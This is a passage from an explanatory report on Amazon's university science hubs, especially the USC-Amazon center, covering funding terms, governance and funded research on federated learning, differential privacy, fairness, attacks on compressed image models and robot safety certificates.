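# Amazon's university science hubs and the USC-Amazon Center on Secure and Trusted Machine Learning

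## How Amazon set up its university hubs, 2020 to 2022

Amazon's university hubs are research partnerships with individual American universities. Amazon funds each hub for several years, and the university's professors and doctoral students do the research, mostly in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. The first five opened between September 2020 and February 2022, at Columbia University, the University of Southern California (USC), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Washington. Columbia and USC call theirs centers and the other three call theirs science hubs, but all five are set up in much the same way. Similar partnerships followed at Virginia Tech (2022), Johns Hopkins University, UT Austin, the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon University.

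Amazon Science's history of the program, *A new paradigm for partnership between industry and academia*, dates the launch to 2019, with Columbia as the first hub. But Columbia announced its center in September 2020 and set the first proposal deadline for 23 October that year. Presumably Amazon began planning the program internally in 2019.

### A hub compared with an Amazon Research Award

Amazon already funded academics through the Amazon Research Awards (ARA), an open competition. Amazon publishes a list of topics, professors at any eligible university send in proposals, and each winner gets a single grant. Amazon Science's *AWS AI call for proposals*, from the 2020 round, offered one-year gifts averaging no more than $70,000 in cash. Winners could also get an average of up to $100,000 in credits for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The awards have stayed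 about that size. University at Albany's *Amazon Science*, a notice to faculty about the spring 2026 round, gives a range of $50,000 to $80,000.

A hub ties Amazon to one institution for longer, and only that institution's researchers can apply for its project money. USC's *Call For Proposals* (2021), for example, invited USC faculty to compete for the first round of funding and promised a new competition every year. University administrators and Amazon program managers run the hubs together. At UCLA, an advisory group with members from both sides, led by computer science professor Jens Palsberg, solicits proposals, picks the winners and reviews fellowship nominations. At the University of Washington, the university's advisory group and Amazon chose the first faculty awards in a joint review, according to the UW Amazon Science Hub. At the USC-Amazon Center for Secure and Trusted Machine Learning,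 an academic director shares the daily work with Daniel Marcu, the Amazon liaison.

Like an ARA, a hub grant can give a professor roughly a year of funding, about $100,000, for a proposal on a topic from Amazon's list. But hub applicants compete with colleagues from their own campus, the hub also pays for students and events, and the same Amazon scientists can come back each year.

### The five launches

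| University and host school | Launch | First research focus | Stated aims | Disclosed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, Columbia Engineering | September 2020 | AI in general | Responsible AI research, education and outreach | $5 million over five years |
| USC, Viterbi School of Engineering | 28 January 2021 | Privacy, security and trustworthiness in machine learning | Methods that protect privacy and scale to billions of users | No public figure found |
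| MIT, Schwarzman College of Computing | 4 October 2021 | AI and robotics | Share the benefits broadly and widen participation in research | Five years of funding; no public figure found |
| UCLA, Samueli School of Engineering | 29 October 2021 | AI, with attention to bias, fairness and accountability | Use AI research on pressing social problems | $1 million for the first year, renewable for up to four more |
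| Washington, College of Engineering | February 2022 | Robotics | Advance robotics and AI on problems that Amazon identifies | $1.9 million to start |

Columbia Engineering disclosed the most about its funding, which was $1 million a year for five years. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA and Amazon Join Forces to Create Science Hub* (2021) reports $1 million for the first year, after which the two sides could renew the agreement up to four times. Four renewals at the same rate would have matched Columbia's total, but they were not guaranteed. Holtz's *UW and Amazon announce creation of the Science Hub* reports an "initial investment" of $1.9 million at Washington but gives no period for spending it. USC Viterbi and MIT announced no sum, although Amazon Science said that MIT's funding would run for five years.

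These amounts are fairly small compared with Amazon's other gifts to the same universities. Earlier in 2020, Amazon had given Columbia $2.5 million for a clinical trial of a plasma therapy for COVID-19, half of what the new center would receive over five years. Amazon also gave the University of Washington $10 million toward a computer science building in 2016 and endowed two professorships there at $1 million each in 2012, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

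The first topics seem to reflect which part of Amazon backed each hub. Prem Natarajan, a vice president at Alexa AI, the group behind Amazon's voice assistant, spoke for the company at the Columbia and USC launches. At MIT and Washington, Amazon's speakers came mostly from robotics, and at Washington they also included the head of customer fulfillment, the business that runs the warehouses. This is an inference from who appeared in the announcements, but a remark by Siddhartha Srinivasa, then director of Robotics AI at Amazon, supports it. He said at the MIT launch that the hub's ways of collaborating were now open to Amazon's other business areas "beyond Robotics too". If the inference is right, USC's focus on privacy had a good deal to do with Alexa, which listens to people in their homes.

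### What a hub pays for

Most hubs run a yearly call for proposals. The Columbia Center of Artificial Intelligence Technology (CAIT) asks for 12-month projects. According to its *FAQs*, faculty from any school of the university can apply, and their projects may include postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and research staff. CAIT strongly encourages applicants to bring in a collaborator from Amazon. It has no premises of its own, so the research happens in the professors' existing labs. Washington's first faculty awards were worth up to $100,000 each for a year. USC's first projects dealt with privacy and fairness.

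The hubs offered fellowships to doctoral students, and MIT also offered them to postdoctoral researchers. A fellowship ties a student to the company more closely than a research grant would. Columbia's fellowships lasted two years and went to engineering students. USC gave its fellows the title of Amazon ML (machine learning) Fellow and a mentor among Amazon's scientists. UCLA's fellowships were worth $70,000 a year, were open to students in the second to fourth year of a doctorate, and included an invitation to apply for paid summer internships at Amazon. UCLA's entire first-year budget would have covered only 14 of these fellowships, so a hub of this size has to choose between funding students and funding projects.

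The hubs also planned events. USC planned an annual public research symposium, workshops, and "training and recruiting events" for university and high school students. Washington scheduled a roundtable for March 2022, a month after its hub launched, where professors and Amazon staff would look for problems that interested both.

### Gifts, sponsored research and overhead

Companies fund university labs through either gifts or sponsored research, and the hubs use both. A gift is a donation to the university, while sponsored research is done under a negotiated contract, usually with a defined task, a detailed budget, an end date and reports to the sponsor. At MIT, gifts paid for fellowships and events, and separate sponsored funds paid for faculty projects. Columbia chooses between the two for each project, depending on the type of research. Washington makes its seed grants as gifts, and UW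 Amazon Science Hub's *Gift-funded Research Projects* says that a seed project may lead to a sponsored contract with one or more Amazon units.

The two forms differ most visibly in overhead, the charge for indirect costs such as buildings, shared equipment and administration. A sponsor pays this on top of the direct costs of the project. In a training session for MIT staff, Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues (2017), in *Gifts vs. Grants*, set out the rates at the time:

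- Sponsored research carried overhead of 59% on most direct costs.
- Spending from a gift carried 10% on materials, travel, equipment and graduate research assistants.
- Faculty salaries and fellows' stipends carried nothing when a gift paid for them.

A sponsor would therefore have paid $159,000 for $100,000 of materials and travel, while the same spending would have taken $110,000 from a gift. A staff researcher's salary, however, carried the full 59% overhead even on gift money. Overhead pays for things like lighting and buildings, and Canizares and colleagues said bluntly that MIT has to cover whatever the funder does not. A gift is therefore a good deal for Amazon and the professor, partly at the university's expense.

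Such gifts are nearly free of overhead, and people often describe them as entirely free. Washington takes 5% of each hub gift, and Columbia lets each of its schools charge up to 10% of what the school spends from gifts. The Amazon Research Awards (ARA) work the same way in practice. Amazon does not allow indirect costs in an ARA budget, but the University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026) instructs faculty to include the university's gift assessment and stay under the cap, so the fee comes out of the research money.

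On control, the rules for gifts are strict. Columbia University's *Can my agreement be a gift?* lists things a donor can never have in a gift agreement:

- the power to direct the research, or to steer it toward a particular result;
- technical reports, data or analysis from the funded work;
- patents, licences or early access to findings;
- the right to select or lead an advisory committee, or to hold half its seats.

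Amazon's terms for ARA gifts fit this pattern. The company keeps no rights to the intellectual property and encourages recipients to publish their results and release their code. The University of Washington's 2024 calls for proposals made publication and open-source release the default for gift-funded projects.

Sponsored research gives the company more rights, but limited ones. The University of Washington keeps ownership of every invention from its own research, according to its *Agreement Considerations*. The sponsor usually gets a free licence to use the written reports and data internally, and sometimes the first right to negotiate a commercial licence, which may be exclusive. It can review a paper before release, usually for no more than 30 days, and ask the university to remove confidential information or delay publication, typically for another 30 days at most. MIT is a little more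 generous with software, letting sponsors take a royalty-free licence to use specified code commercially, according to *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, a guide from its computer science laboratory, CSAIL. MIT's sponsors cannot fix the price of a patent licence in the research contract, because American tax rules require a fair market price at the time the patent becomes available.

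These are general policies, and a particular agreement can depart from them. The hub agreements do not appear to be public. Washington came closest to disclosing its terms. At the launch, a university spokesperson told GeekWire that there would be no restrictions on scientific publications, that the university would own all the intellectual property, and that most or all of the software would probably be open source.

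Amazon helps choose which proposals win at UCLA and Washington, which fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a gift. Columbia's rules, by comparison, would bar a donor from holding half or more of the seats on an advisory committee. Amazon's role need not breach any rules, since each university sets its own and a company may decide which proposals to support before it hands over the money. Amazon has a say in the topics and the winners, but if the money is a gift, it has very little formal say after that.

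### Amazon Scholars

Many of the people who connected Amazon and the universities already worked for both. An Amazon Scholar keeps a university post while working part-time for Amazon or spending a sabbatical there. Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars* describes the duties as advising business leaders on strategy, solving technical problems on a team's roadmap and guiding junior researchers. In 2020 Amazon added a similar position, Visiting Academic, for people who do not yet have tenure or have only just received it. The company has counted more than 250 people in the two groups. According to GeekWire, the nine or more Scholars at Washington in 2022 spent between 20% and 90% of their time at Amazon.

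The first directors at Columbia and USC were both Scholars. Shih-Fu Chang, an engineering professor and senior dean, ran the Columbia center, and eight other Columbia academics were Scholars when it opened. Salman Avestimehr, who led a laboratory for information theory and machine learning, ran the one at USC. Stefano Soatto, a UCLA professor on leave as a vice president at Amazon Web Services, helped create UCLA's hub. Srinivasa, the robotics director who spoke at the MIT launch, also held an endowed chair at Washington.

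Columbia has a procedure for some possible conflicts of interest. Scholars may apply to the center for money if they disclose their position, keep their Amazon work clearly separate from their campus research and meet the requirements of the university's conflict-of-interest committee. The center's FAQs do not cover a director who is also on Amazon's payroll, as the director was when the center started.

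### Why Amazon and the universities wanted the hubs

Amazon's general argument for the hubs concerns a shortage of researchers. From the mid-2010s, as deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) grew, technology companies hired professors away from universities, sometimes whole research groups at once. Amazon Science argues that this eventually hurts everyone, because those professors would have trained the next generation of researchers. The Scholars program lets academics work for Amazon without resigning from their universities, and the hubs extend the partnership to faculty who are not Scholars. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from a company that, by its own admission, needed the same people.

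Hiring came up more directly at USC. An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the company chose USC partly because the center would deepen its access to graduate talent. Avestimehr, the center's new director, made a similar point. *USC Viterbi and Amazon create new USC-Amazon Center*, in the student newspaper Daily Trojan, reports him as saying that Amazon stood to gain a lot from working with USC's people.

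The universities talked more about Amazon's research problems than about its money. Joshua Smith, the first director at Washington, called real-world challenges of the kind Amazon faces "increasingly a scarce strategic resource" for researchers in robotics and AI. A university lab can build a robot arm, but it has no warehouse full of oddly shaped parcels to test it on. Soatto made a similar case at UCLA, and added that the hub should help professors whose ideas needed more resources than their labs had. MIT also wanted to cut the administrative work of starting each new project. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT and Amazon establish the Science Hub* (2021) explains that a standing hub would do this by giving Amazon's gifts and contracts a recognized route into the university.

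Amazon's stated reason for the USC center in particular was customer trust. Natarajan said trust was "of paramount importance" to the company and required the highest standards of security and privacy in handling customer data. Amazon had recently faced a public backlash after people learned that human reviewers listened to some Alexa recordings, and had responded with a setting that let users opt out. Avestimehr thought many companies besides Amazon could benefit from the center's research. Amazon declined to comment on whether it would use that research in its own products.

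## The USC center's first projects on privacy and fairness, 2021 to 2023

In its first two years the USC center mostly funded work on federated learning, a way to train one model on many people's data while the data stays on their phones or in their hospitals. Seven of the center's first ten grants had "federated learning" in the title. Voice assistants such as Alexa are an obvious use for the method, since a company could in principle improve the assistant without collecting recordings.

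### Who ran the center and what it funded

Salman Avestimehr directed the center in both years. Prem Natarajan of Alexa AI was Amazon's first liaison, and Daniel Marcu later took over from him. USC and Amazon also each supplied three members of an advisory board, and all six changed after the first year:

- **2021–22:** Shrikanth Narayanan, Cyrus Shahabi and Kristina Lerman from USC; Shankar Ananthakrishnan, Arindam Mandal and Shiv Vitaladevuni from Amazon.
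- **2022–23:** Xiang Ren, Yan Liu and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi from USC; Yang Liu, Karthik Ramakrishnan and Eshan Bhatnagar from Amazon.

Two USC professors and two Amazon researchers reviewed all the proposals for the center's first projects, according to *Opening Remarks*, Avestimehr's (2021) slides for the center's kick-off meeting. They had planned to fund four projects but chose five because of the strong response. Each project then got one or two named contacts at Amazon.

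| Year | Investigators | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Xiang Ren, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi | Federated Learning for Natural Language Processing |
| 2021–22 | Aleksandra Korolova, Marc Juarez | Reconciling Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning |
| 2021–22 | Shrikanth Narayanan | Federated Learning for Human-centered Experience and Perception Modeling with Biobehavioral Data |
| 2021–22 | Keith Burghardt | Fast Fair Decentralized Learning |
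| 2021–22 | José Luis Ambite, Muhammad Naveed, Paul Thompson | Efficient Federated Learning in Heterogeneous and Corrupted Environments by Secure Performance Weighting |
| 2022–23 | Urbashi Mitra | Bilinear mechanisms for physical layer security in the Internet of Things |
| 2022–23 | Shrikanth Narayanan | Second year of the project above |
| 2022–23 | Antonio Ortega | Deep learning and data geometry |
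| 2022–23 | Konstantinos Psounis | Federated learning with secure aggregation |
| 2022–23 | Meisam Razaviyayn | Fair federated learning with private access to sensitive features |

Narayanan won a grant while sitting on the board. Amazon Science's *USC + Amazon Center on Secure and Trusted Machine Learning selects initial research projects* quotes Avestimehr thanking board members for helping with the reviews, but it does not name the four reviewers, so it is unclear whether Narayanan was one of them. Ren and Soltanolkotabi joined the board after winning grants in the first round. The sizes of the grants do not appear to be public.

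USC Viterbi Magazine's *We Moved Fast. We Broke Things* describes the first five projects for a general audience. Ambite's team wanted hospitals to train a shared predictor without exchanging patient records. Narayanan wanted a voice assistant to extract only what it needs from a recording, without picking up other information about the speaker, such as their mental state. Ren worked on doctors' free-form notes about patients, Burghardt on reducing bias in models trained across many small devices, and Korolova on auditing AI systems from the outside.

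The second cohort was a little broader. It included Mitra's work on the security of connected devices and Ortega's work on explaining what neural networks do (Amazon Science, *USC + Amazon Center on Secure and Trusted Machine Learning selects five new research projects*).

The center awarded two of the three doctoral fellowships it offered for 2021–22, to Chaoyang He for federated learning and Ninareh Mehrabi for fairness. Its page *Amazon ML Fellows for 2022-2023* lists three more fellows. Sina Shaham studied how privacy and fairness affect each other in location data, Yunhao Ge worked on explainable computer vision, and Jiao Sun on controlling the text that language models generate.

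### Federated learning and its cost in accuracy

Federated learning proceeds in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model to the participants, which may be phones, hospitals or companies.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data and works out how the model's parameters should change.
3. Each participant sends those changes, called an update, back to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and applies the average to the model. Then the next round begins.

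Federated learning keeps the raw data where it is, but the model tends to perform worse because each participant's data is a small and unrepresentative sample. *FedNLP* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on language models. The paper acknowledges a grant and a fellowship from the center. The team included Ren, Soltanolkotabi, Avestimehr and the fellow Chaoyang He, and also Christophe Dupuy and Rahul Gupta of Alexa AI, who were Amazon's contacts for two of the center's projects. The first version appeared in April 2021, before the center's projects started that July, so the center probably paid for only part of the work.

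In one test, the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. With the roughly 11,300 training posts in one place, the model classified 86.9% of the test posts correctly. When they divided the posts among simulated participants, each with its own mix of topics, accuracy was 55.1% after 28 rounds of training.

The researchers also tried to reduce traffic between the server and participants by freezing parts of the model, which left fewer parameters to send. When they froze the embedding layer and the first four of six further layers, accuracy barely dropped in ordinary training, where it was still 85.5%, but it fell to 30.7% in federated training. Results from ordinary training can therefore be a poor guide to federated training.

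The size of the accuracy gap depends on the setup. More training rounds might have narrowed it, and the researchers created the uneven split themselves because real private text is hard to get. They wrote that they had not analyzed how much private information the updates leak, so *FedNLP* has no evidence on how much privacy federated learning provides in return for the lost accuracy.

### Secure aggregation with three participants

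In federated learning, a participant's update can reveal much about the data it was computed from, because someone who sees the update can search for data that would have produced it. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers have rebuilt training images this way.

Secure aggregation is the usual defense. It lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual one. Suppose participants A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask: 4 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask to their value and the other subtracts it from theirs.

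- A sends 3 + 4 + 7 = 14.
- B sends 5 − 4 + 2 = 3.
- C sends 9 − 7 − 2 = 0.

The server adds 14, 3 and 0 and gets 17, the same as 3 + 5 + 9, because the masks cancel out. A real update is a long list of numbers, and every number gets its own random mask from a very large range, so what each participant sends looks random. Practical protocols can also recover the sum when a participant drops out halfway.

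The server still learns the total, which sometimes reveals the individual values. For example, if no value can be negative and the total is 0, every value must be 0. Collusion is a bigger problem. If B and C share their values and know the total, they can compute A's value as 17 − 5 − 9 = 3.

The server can also learn more from several rounds than from one. If C sits out the next round and the other two values stay the same, the total drops to 8, and the server can infer that C held 9. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Jinhyun So and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to choose each round's participants that protects against this over any number of rounds. Avestimehr was one of the researchers, but whether the center funded the work is unconfirmed.

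### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation makes no promise about what the total reveals. Differential privacy does. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. A randomized algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

When ε is small, adding or changing one person's data can make any result only slightly more likely. Ignoring δ, the result's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, but by as much as about 148 when ε = 5, a much weaker guarantee. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails. An algorithm usually meets the definition by adding random noise, and more noise means more privacy but a less accurate model.

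Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) point out in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* that federated learning offers no formal privacy guarantee by itself. They combined it with differential privacy and secure aggregation. Each participant adds a little noise to its update before masking it. This noise is too weak to protect a single update, but the server sees only the sum of the updates, and the combined noise in that sum is strong enough to provide a meaningful guarantee.

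### How much the total gives away

Elkordy and colleagues (2023) studied how much protection secure aggregation gives without any added noise. They reasoned that other people's updates already work somewhat like noise. Psounis and Avestimehr were on the team, and the published paper acknowledges a gift from Amazon through the center.

They measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. For the simplest form of federated learning, in which each participant computes one update from one batch of examples, they proved that the leakage *I* about a participant's update in a single round is at most

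$$I\;\le\;\frac{C\,d^{*}}{(N-1)\,B}+\frac{d^{*}}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

Here *N* is the number of participants, not counting any who collude with the server, *B* is the batch size, *C* is a constant, and *d\** is roughly the number of independent directions in which the updates vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, so doubling *N* about halves the limit. The limit also grows with every round, so 100 rounds can leak up to 100 times as much as one.

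The experiments spread two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), across as many as 50 simulated users. With more than 20 users, the estimated leakage per round was below 2% of the information in a user's batch for MNIST and below 5% for CIFAR-10. When users trained on all their images in each round, leakage was under 0.1% of the information in their data.

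A further test on MNIST added differential privacy. With 1,000 users and almost no noise (ε = 5,000), estimated leakage was 0.046%. Much stronger noise (ε = 5) only cut it to 0.034%. Adding noise also reduced the model's accuracy, from more than 90% at ε = 5,000 to below 50% at ε = 10. By this measure, having many users provides most of the protection with little loss of accuracy.

In *New paper at PETS'23*, Avestimehr called the result very promising and wrote that federated systems become more private as more users join. That is true on average, but the measure cannot distinguish a little information about every image from a complete copy of one. Each user had 1,200 MNIST images, so even 0.1% of the information in them is slightly more than one image's worth.

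Elkordy and colleagues described a case where secure aggregation cannot satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. If only one user's update is nonzero at some position, the total at that position reveals that user's value. They considered such cases unlikely in practice. Their proof also assumes that all users' data comes from the same distribution and relies on a statistical condition that they could not justify for many modern neural networks. In their experiments, leakage also fell with more users when the data was uneven across users, but those experiments used small models.

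*Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) is less reassuring. It tests whether a server with two candidate updates can work out, from a single round, which one a participant sent, and it concludes that secure aggregation does not keep this private. This need not contradict the earlier result, because choosing between two candidates takes only one bit of information, and a leak of 0.1% in the MNIST experiment would be hundreds of bits.

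All of these results assume that the server follows the protocol. By 2023, researchers had also studied servers that violate it. By changing the model's architecture, such a server could recover up to 80% of the training data from sums over as many as 100 participants. It could also add fake participants that contribute nothing. In the example above, if B and C were fakes holding 0, the total would be A's value. Adding noise as well can provide a privacy guarantee for each individual, with some loss of accuracy.

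### Why privacy and fairness can conflict

To check whether a model treats women and men equally, or to correct it if it doesn't, someone has to know which people in the data are women and which are men. But people may want to keep their sex, race and similar attributes private.

Differential privacy adds a second difficulty, because noise strong enough to hide one person can obscure the figures for a minority while barely affecting those for the majority. One person can change the error rate by up to 5 percentage points in a group of 20, but by at most 0.05 points in a group of 2,000.

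Federated learning makes this even harder. Each participant has only its own data, which may come almost entirely from one group, so a correction that looks right locally can be wrong for the whole population. Korolova and Juarez's project, Razaviyayn's project and Shaham's fellowship all addressed the conflict between privacy and fairness.

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to make a shared model fairer while each participant keeps its own data. Each participant corrects for bias on its data and then measures how fair the shared model is on that data. The server uses secure aggregation to compute the same measure across all participants. In the next average, it gives more weight to participants whose local result is close to the overall result. Avestimehr and Chaoyang He were on the team, but the preprint names no funder, so it does not count as the center's output.

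The main measure was the equal opportunity difference. Among people who belong in the positive class, it is the share the model correctly identifies in the disadvantaged group minus the share in the advantaged group, and zero is ideal. The researchers tested this on census data with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and split the data so that participants had very different mixes of women and men.

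Ordinary federated learning scored −0.174, so the model failed to identify high-earning women far more often than high-earning men. *FairFed*, combined with a standard method of reweighting the data, brought this to −0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. Another method, FedFB, did almost as well, at −0.019, but it requires participants to tell the server how the model performs on each group.

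The gain was smaller on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, where the same version of *FairFed* only moved the score from −0.065 to −0.057. When participants had similar data, it did little better than local correction alone. In a test that treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as participants, local correction made the model slightly less fair, and *FairFed* improved the score from −0.062 to −0.050. The largest improvement came in predicting stress among hospital nurses, where the score went from −0.199 to 0.004, but that model answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 55.6% of the time, little better than random guessing.

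*FairFed* also solves only part of the privacy problem. The server never sees anyone's sex or race, but each participant still has to record it. The method releases new totals every round without adding noise, so it has the same weaknesses as secure aggregation.

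## What the Columbia, MIT, UCLA and Washington hubs funded, 2021 to 2025

The USC center's early grants went mainly to privacy and fairness research, but the other four hubs spent most of their money on other topics. Columbia funded a wide range of research, MIT and Washington funded mostly robotics, and UCLA funded a lot of medical research. Of the 80 projects these four hubs listed, about 16 were mainly about safety, security, privacy, robustness or fairness.

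| Hub | Rounds covered | Projects | Fellows | Mainly safety, security, privacy, robustness or fairness | Most common subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 2021–2023 | 14 | 8 | 4 | No single one |
| MIT | 2021–2025 | 36 | 7 | 6 | Robotics |
| UCLA | 2022 and 2024 | 14 | At least 13 | 4 | Health |
| Washington | 2022–2024 | 16 | 9 | 2 | Warehouse robotics |

These counts are rough because they rely on titles and short descriptions. For example, they leave out a Columbia project that could reasonably count as safety research, on software agents that stop and ask a person for help when they are unsure. MIT's list also omits a 2022 project on training language models, although the university had announced it, and no public list of UCLA's 2023 projects was found.

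The hubs' pages seldom list the papers that came out of their projects, so they can't be used to count the hubs' output. A paper's acknowledgements sometimes identify hub funding, as in one Columbia case below. No paper with confirmed hub funding was found for UCLA or Washington.

### Columbia's mix of topics

The Columbia Center of AI Technology's *Funded Projects & Fellows* describes five projects from 2021, five from 2022 and four from 2023. One of the 2021 projects was research by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden on fairness and incentives, including what happens when people change their behavior to get a better result from a model. For instance, if a bank's model favors people with several credit cards, some applicants will open cards they don't need, and the number of cards will become a worse guide to who repays.

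In 2023 Elias Bareinboim won a grant to study fairness in terms of cause and effect. Suppose a bank's model approves fewer loans for one group than for another. The model may be using group membership directly, or it may be using income, which differs between the groups for other reasons. Bareinboim planned to work out how much of the gap comes from each cause, since people may accept some causes but not others.

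Other projects were much closer to Amazon's main business. Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Center of AI Technology Announces Faculty Research Awards* (2021) includes a project on how much stock a retailer should hold when it sells many products from many warehouses. A 2022 project was about how to choose products for small warehouses near city centers, where space is scarce. But Columbia also paid for research on describing works of art, and on using recorded conversations between nurses and patients to predict which patients will need hospital care.

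The eight fellows worked mainly on language, causal inference and decisions under uncertainty. Bareinboim and Kathleen McKeown, an Amazon Scholar, each led a project in both 2021 and 2023 and each advised a 2023 fellow, so their two research groups received a sizable share of the awards.

The center kept funding projects after 2023. Currin (2025) reports in *Celebrating Five Years of Industry-Academia Partnership in AI* that at the center's April 2025 symposium, Junfeng Yang presented EDITGUARDIAN, a framework for editing code safely without changing what it does.

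### Compressed models that fail where the originals do not

Yang was also on the team for *A Tale of Two Models*, a 2022 project about AI on small devices. A phone or camera often can't run a full-size neural network, so engineers compress it. They may store each of its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 (quantization) or set unimportant parameters to zero (pruning). The project description mentions Amazon's Echo, Ring and Fire devices.

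*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) compared three image classifiers with their 8-bit versions. ResNet50 was right 72.1% of the time before compression and 70.1% after, but on 8.1% of the images one version was right and the other wrong. Only the original was right on 1,510 images, and only the compressed version on 925, so the compressed version's gains offset most of its new errors in the overall score. For the other two classifiers, the share of images on which only one version was right was 6.3% and 7.9%. Pruned models differed from their originals even more, on 17.1% to 33.5% of images.

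The team then tested whether an attacker could exploit these differences. They started with images that both versions classified correctly and made changes too small for a person to notice. The attack succeeded if the compressed model got the altered image wrong while the original model still got it right.

| What the attacker had access to | Success against quantized models |
|---|---|
| Both models | 92.3–97% |
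| The compressed model only | 71.1–96.2% |
| Neither model's parameters | 30.3–77.2% |

A standard attack succeeded only 30.2–50.9% of the time, mostly because it fooled the original model as well. An attack that doesn't fool the original is harder to notice, because companies usually check and debug that model, and an engineer who runs a suspicious image through it sees nothing wrong. In a face recognition test, such an attack worked 98% of the time, even though the two versions had nearly the same accuracy, 99.4% and 99.0%.

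Training a model on deliberately altered images helped a lot. In one test it cut the attack's success rate to 12.8%, close to the standard attack's 10.5%. A retuned version of the attack did better. The experiments changed image files directly, which is easier than fooling a camera in someone's house. Still, the disagreement on ordinary images is a good reason to test the compressed model itself before shipping it.

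The clearest example of a paper from the four hubs is by Hao and colleagues, who acknowledge a grant from the Columbia center in collaboration with Amazon, and funding from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and several other companies.

### A private market for datasets

Eugene Wu and Rachel Cummings won a 2023 grant for DataEx, a data market protected by differential privacy. DataEx would help researchers find extra data to improve models they had already trained. Hospitals and schools may have useful records that they cannot share, so they would upload noisy summaries instead. The system would search these for the datasets most likely to help. The plan included a version for the Columbia campus.

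Wu's group published a method for this in the same year, in *Saibot* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Cummings was not one of the researchers, and it is unconfirmed whether the center funded the work. Every query on private data uses up part of its privacy budget ε, and one search may need hundreds of queries. If a search divides a budget of ε = 1 equally among 329 candidate datasets, each gets only about 0.003, and the noise added to protect privacy then obscures the data.

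Their solution is to add the noise once, to totals that the system can reuse. To predict *y* from *x* with a straight line, for example, the best slope is

$$\beta=\frac{n\sum xy-\sum x\sum y}{n\sum x^{2}-\left(\sum x\right)^{2}}$$

This needs only five numbers: the row count *n* and the totals of *x*, *y*, *xy* and *x*². The search then works like this:

1. Each data provider computes its totals, adds noise and uploads them.
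2. To test a dataset that has the same columns as the researcher's, the system adds the two sets of totals together.
3. To test one that adds new columns, it matches totals through a shared column, such as the name of a school. The provider must then supply separate noisy totals for every school.
4. The system fits a simple model to the combined totals and checks whether the predictions improve.

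Differential privacy covers anything computed later from the noisy totals, so the system can repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as it likes.

The researchers tested this on 329 public datasets from New York City, running five searches for data that would improve predictions about schools. They measured success by *r*², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. The private search reached about 50–90% of the *r*² of a search without noise, while the other private methods stayed below 0.02. The private search did worse when few rows shared each value of the matching column, because the noise was large compared with the totals. With only 10 datasets to search, a method that adds noise after combining the data did better, but it requires everyone to trust the search company.

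The privacy budget applies to each dataset separately. Someone whose records appear in ten datasets, each with ε = 1, could have a combined ε of 10, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. The search also relies on linear models, so it may miss data that would only help a more complex model.

Mileena, a second system from the group, uses the same totals to return results within a few seconds. *The Fast and the Private* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also describes early work on using language models to clean the data before upload. Wu and Cummings were still working on dataset search in April 2025, when they presented it at the Columbia symposium.

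### Robotics and safety certificates at MIT

About half of the 36 projects listed by the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing are about robots. They include work on handling objects, planning the movements of hundreds of robots at once, and building robot fingers with a sense of touch. The rest are mostly about language models, video and databases.

The topics match the parts of Amazon involved, as they did at the launch. The hub's advisory committee has had members from Amazon Robotics, Alexa AI and Prime Video, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, which also names three Alexa fellows and four robotics fellows. Several projects are of obvious use to Amazon, such as those on routing vehicles in warehouses and improving video streaming. The hub also paid economists to evaluate Amazon's scholarship program for future engineers. Other projects, such as one on checking processor designs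 for security flaws, would be useful to almost any computer company.

Two of MIT's six safety and security projects concern processors and encryption software. The other four deal with AI or robots. Luca Carlone led or co-led two of them. Pulkit Agrawal's project is on automatically searching for failures in systems whose inner workings are hidden, and Jonathan How's is on delivery robots.

One of the hub's first four gifts funded How's project. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Amazon and MIT announce Science Hub gift project awards* (2022) explains that How wanted formal safety guarantees for robots that navigate with neural networks. The method computes every position the robot could reach over some period. If none of those positions overlaps an obstacle, the robot cannot hit one in that time, provided the model of the robot is right. How's group could already do this for fixed obstacles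 and wanted to extend it to moving ones, which is harder because pedestrians are unpredictable.

The hub has published little more than the title of Carlone's project, "Certifiably Safe Machine Learning for Autonomy". Two papers from Carlone's group show what a certificate can mean in robotics, though hub funding for them is unconfirmed. Both are about pose estimation, which is working out an object's position and orientation so that, for instance, a robot can pick it up. A neural network can do this quickly, but it may be badly wrong without warning.

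*Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022) adds two checks:

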